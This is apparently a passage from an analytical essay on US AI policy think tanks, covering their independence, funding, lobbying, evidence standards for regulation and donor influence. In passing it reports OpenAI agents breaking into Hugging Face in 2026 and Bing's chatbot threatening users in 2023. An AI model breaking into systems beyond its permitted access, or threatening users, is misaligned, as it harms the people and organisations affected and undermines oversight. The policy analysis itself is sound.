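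It is often hard to tell tact from self-censorship, because people who want to change a president's mind commonly praise him first, whether or not they are holding anything back. Ball began his testimony by praising Trump's 2019 decision, and said that the debate over chip controls was "not my focus today". The hearing was about equipment, so he had a good reason to leave chips out, but doing so also kept him out of a quarrel between the White House and many members of Congress. Hammond praised Trump for refusing to sell Blackwell chips and saved most of his criticism for Nvidia. Yet he also pointed out that the government had lifted limits on the H20 shortly after Nvidia's chief executive paid for a dinner with the president, which reflected badly on Trump. He kept writing about chip smuggling after Nvidia's representatives met him to insist that there was none. Brian Mast, the Republican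 behind the House version of the AI Overwatch Act, presented his bill as support for the president's own policy.

FAI faced a harder test in early 2026, after the Pentagon declared Anthropic a "supply chain risk". FAI had good relations with the administration, and the energy secretary and the heads of two other federal agencies had appeared at its gala in November. Two FAI staff members still filed a brief supporting Anthropic's emergency request in court, according to the Foundation for American Innovation (2026). They argued that the government must follow the process set by Congress before excluding a company from federal contracts. FAI's president and executive vice president also wrote that blacklisting Anthropic would weaken American leadership in AI. In the same quarter, Hammond welcomed the White House's AI policy framework as real progress.

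FAI was therefore willing to oppose the administration publicly on a subject the administration cared about. But it did so in defence of an AI company, which fits its aim of promoting AI. The episode is weaker evidence that FAI would press an unwelcome warning about the dangers of a company's models. FAI doesn't simply protect the industry, as that autumn it had published a study criticising how 11 large technology companies had operated in China. But that study was about national interest and values, not the safety of AI models.

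Researchers could look for softened warnings by comparing what think tanks asked for before and after the summer and autumn of 2026, when OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face and several people resigned from AI companies over safety. Officials were already alarmed by then, so an organisation that had been holding back could ask for more at little risk. But the break-in was also new evidence, which could have changed people's minds. A good comparison would separate proposals related to the break-in, such as rules for AI agents, from unrelated ones, such as checks on DNA orders. If an organisation became much bolder about both, it had probably been holding back before.

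### Research and lobbying

The Center for AI Policy closed in 2025 because it ran out of money. In his appeal for donations, Green-Lowe reported that a staff averaging about six had held 406 meetings with congressional offices in under two years, hosted 20 events and produced 14 research papers. He said that traditional donors had declined to keep the organisation going, and that it would have to close within 30 days unless others funded it.

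Green-Lowe blamed the way funders think about policy. In a series of posts, which *An Activist View of AI Governance* summarises, he estimated that the field had three researchers for every advocate. He argued that good ideas don't spread by themselves, and that many proposals had become "orphaned" because nobody had drafted them in detail or taken them to politicians. He attributed this to the main funders' staff, most of whom came from academic research and, in his view, did not see the value of advocacy.

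The tax rules described earlier add to the problem, because donors to a 501(c)(4) get no charitable deduction. Research is also easier to judge, since a funder can read a paper but can't sit in on a private meeting or ask which office accepted an edit. Both give a cautious funder reason to prefer research, even if its staff have no bias.

Some funders did pay for lobbying. Open Philanthropy, now Coefficient Giving, gave Americans for Responsible Innovation large grants for both its charitable and its 501(c)(4) work, according to *AI policy 501(c)(4) recommendations for individual donors*. These grants suggest that it didn't reject advocacy as such, though it may have preferred a particular advocate or a less alarming message. The Center also had problems of its own. Its four founding volunteers had no political experience, and most left soon after it made its first professional hires. It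 didn't reach its full staff of ten until January 2025.

The Center's record is hard to judge. Its meetings show effort but not necessarily influence, and in the lobbying experiments described earlier, information from an outside advocate had little effect on whether legislators backed a bill. None of the bills the Center helped edit passed, though Green-Lowe points out that very few bills passed in that Congress. He valued the relationships with aides mainly because he expected those aides to ask the Center for advice if a serious incident made Congress want a strong law.

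Something like this happened a year after the Center closed. Its model bill had combined compulsory private audits with a small government office that could block a model if an audit did not satisfy it. The FRONTIER Act similarly combined outside audits with a power to suspend a dangerous model. This doesn't show that the Center influenced the bill, since others had proposed audits too. But its staff had spent two years explaining a similar plan to congressional aides, and the Center no longer existed when those aides had a real bill to work on.

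FAI leaves lobbying to its sister organisation, FAI Action, which it launched in March 2026 to work on energy and AI policy. The two are closely linked. For example, Representative Josh Harder spoke at FAI Action's launch party and appeared on an FAI podcast in the same quarter. FAI says its research contributed to his FREEDOM Act, a bill to make permits more predictable.

This arrangement helps research reach people who can use it, something Green-Lowe thought the field lacked. It also makes the research harder for outsiders to judge. When FAI publishes a paper on permits, readers may wonder whether the author wanted to find out what works or to support a bill that colleagues were promoting. The author may have wanted both, which would be acceptable as long as FAI would also publish a finding that hurt the bill.

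### How much evidence to wait for

People who want AI soon tend to ask for proof of harm before they accept a rule, while people worried about a catastrophe don't want to wait for one. An organisation with both aims will have staff who disagree about this. *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) quotes several supporters of waiting, including 17 researchers led by Rishi Bommasani, whose article argues that risks should meet a high standard of evidence before policymakers adopt "highly committal" policies. Another, Martin Casado of the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz, wants policymakers to first understand AI's marginal risk, which is the danger AI adds to what people can already do with existing computer systems.

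It is sensible to ask about marginal risk. If a chatbot tells a would-be poisoner only what a library book would, banning it inconveniences its other users and protects nobody. Rules against dangers that never appear can also take money and attention away from real ones. Opponents of California's 2024 bill on frontier models made this kind of argument. Representative Zoe Lofgren and others wrote to Governor Gavin Newsom that there was little scientific evidence of mass casualties from advanced models, and he vetoed the bill.

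Casper and colleagues reply that the available evidence is a poor guide, partly because companies control so much of it. Microsoft's Bing chatbot sometimes threatened users after its release in February 2023. Microsoft fixed the problem but never published a report on the cause, so other researchers could not learn from it. Some harms are also hard to study in a laboratory. It is relatively easy to stop a model from making openly racist statements, but subtler prejudice remains in how it describes people.

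A good safety record can also mislead. The space shuttle Challenger exploded on its tenth launch in 1986, and Casper and colleagues note that its nine earlier successes led engineers to neglect warnings. If every launch had a 5% chance of disaster, nine in a row would still succeed about 63% of the time (0.95⁹). A frontier developer that has released nine models without a catastrophe has even weaker evidence about the tenth, because the tenth is more capable than the others.

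They also compare today's calls for evidence with earlier campaigns by industry. In 1965, for example, a cancer doctor told Congress to take no action on tobacco without "reasonably positive evidence". The comparison shows that companies can misuse this argument, but not that everyone who makes it is misusing it. Casper and colleagues object that five of the 17 researchers had business interests that their article did not disclose. But another of the 17, Suresh Venkatasubramanian, is the critic of Horizon's fellowships and seems unlikely to side with the industry.

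Casper and colleagues base their own solution on a distinction between substantive rules, which limit what developers may do with their AI systems, and process rules, which limit how they do it. In the food industry, a ban on an ingredient is substantive, while a requirement to print nutrition facts is a process rule. Casper and colleagues accept that uncertainty can be a reason to delay substantive rules, but they argue that it is a reason to adopt process rules sooner, because these produce the missing evidence. They list 15 goals, including a register of frontier models, independent risk assessments, incident reports and protection for whistleblowers. By their count, in February 2025 the European Union had at least partly met 14 of these, while the United States had fully met only one, by having a government institute for AI.

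The best argument against waiting for more evidence before regulating AI is that developers may never record that evidence. Lawyers often advise firms not to mention dangers in emails or reports, since an opponent could use those documents in court. A developer that follows this advice may know about a risk and leave no evidence of it unless a law requires a record.

They are less convincing about the burden on companies. They call the harm from making the wrong company register a model "practically negligible", which seems right if registering only means filling in a form. But an independent assessment costs much more and could delay a release. One of their goals would also let courts compare a developer's safety documents with those of its competitors. That would put pressure on developers to change their practices, so the goal is not purely procedural.

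Organisations with both aims have mostly settled on process rules. FAI's reporting proposal and Ball's draft statute take this approach, as does much of the law California passed in 2025, a year after the veto. Such rules let colleagues who disagree put off deciding what evidence would justify stopping a model.

Bommasani's group asked for a useful blueprint that would set out in advance which policies should follow from which conditions. Casper and colleagues dismiss the group's milestones as too vague, but none of their own 15 goals links policies to conditions in this way. A think tank could write such a commitment in one sentence. For example, if independent testers found that a model greatly helped beginners to make a dangerous virus, the developer could not release it until its safeguards had passed a second test. It would probably be harder to get everyone at a think tank to sign that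 commitment than to support more tests.

### Have think tanks replaced voters?

Hammond (2026), in *Think Tanks Have Defeated Democracy*, makes the broader charge that think tanks' donors, whom nobody elects, can support positions that voters dislike. The charge applies to his own employer. American parties once had local organisations that delivered votes and, in return, brought their communities things like post offices and parks. Reforms against patronage and the spread of primary elections weakened these organisations. Legislators with small staffs then turned for ideas to think tanks and advocacy groups, which get most of their money from a fairly small circle of foundations and rich donors. Hammond, following the political scientist Steven Teles, finds examples of such positions on both sides. Progressive groups took unpopular positions on social issues, while conservative groups were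 more libertarian about trade, immigration and public benefits than conservative voters were.

Hammond, like the political scientist E. J. Fagan, contrasts this with countries whose parties have their own institutes. Germany's Konrad-Adenauer-Stiftung, for example, gets over 95% of its money from the government. Hammond also thinks the American system protects itself, because a think tank that proposed limits on philanthropy would need a philanthropist to pay for the study.

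AI policy provides some support for his charge. The Center for AI Policy had built a network of student groups at 25 colleges and planned to bring hundreds of volunteers to Washington, but a few funders still decided whether it survived. In a letter at the end of 2025, FAI called itself "the center-right's primary vehicle for shaping America's techno-industrial future", a role that in many countries a political party would want for itself.

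But the word "defeated" is too strong. By Hammond's account, the parties had already lost much of their base when think tanks filled the gap, so removing think tanks would not bring the old parties back. Elections also still change AI policy. The Democrats' victory in November 2026 seems to have done more to alter the plans for overriding state AI laws than any think tank's paper.

In Capital Research Center's *A conversation with the Foundation for American Innovation's Samuel Hammond* (2026), Hammond said that independent think tanks bring a wider range of ideas and put pressure on their own side, but also weaken parties and add to polarisation. FAI's support for Anthropic in court is an example of such pressure. A policy institute that belonged to the president's party would have found it much harder to oppose his administration.

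The rest of the answer depends on the kind of decision. Few voters have a view on whether ASML's engineers should need American permission to repair a lithography machine in China, and a party with a million members wouldn't either. If think tanks stopped advising on such questions, congressional aides would hear mostly from the companies that sell the machines. But voters can judge for themselves whether they want AI to develop faster or slower, and how much risk they will accept for its benefits. A think tank's expertise gives it no special authority on those questions, and Hammond's complaint is fair whenever donors and experts settle them in private.
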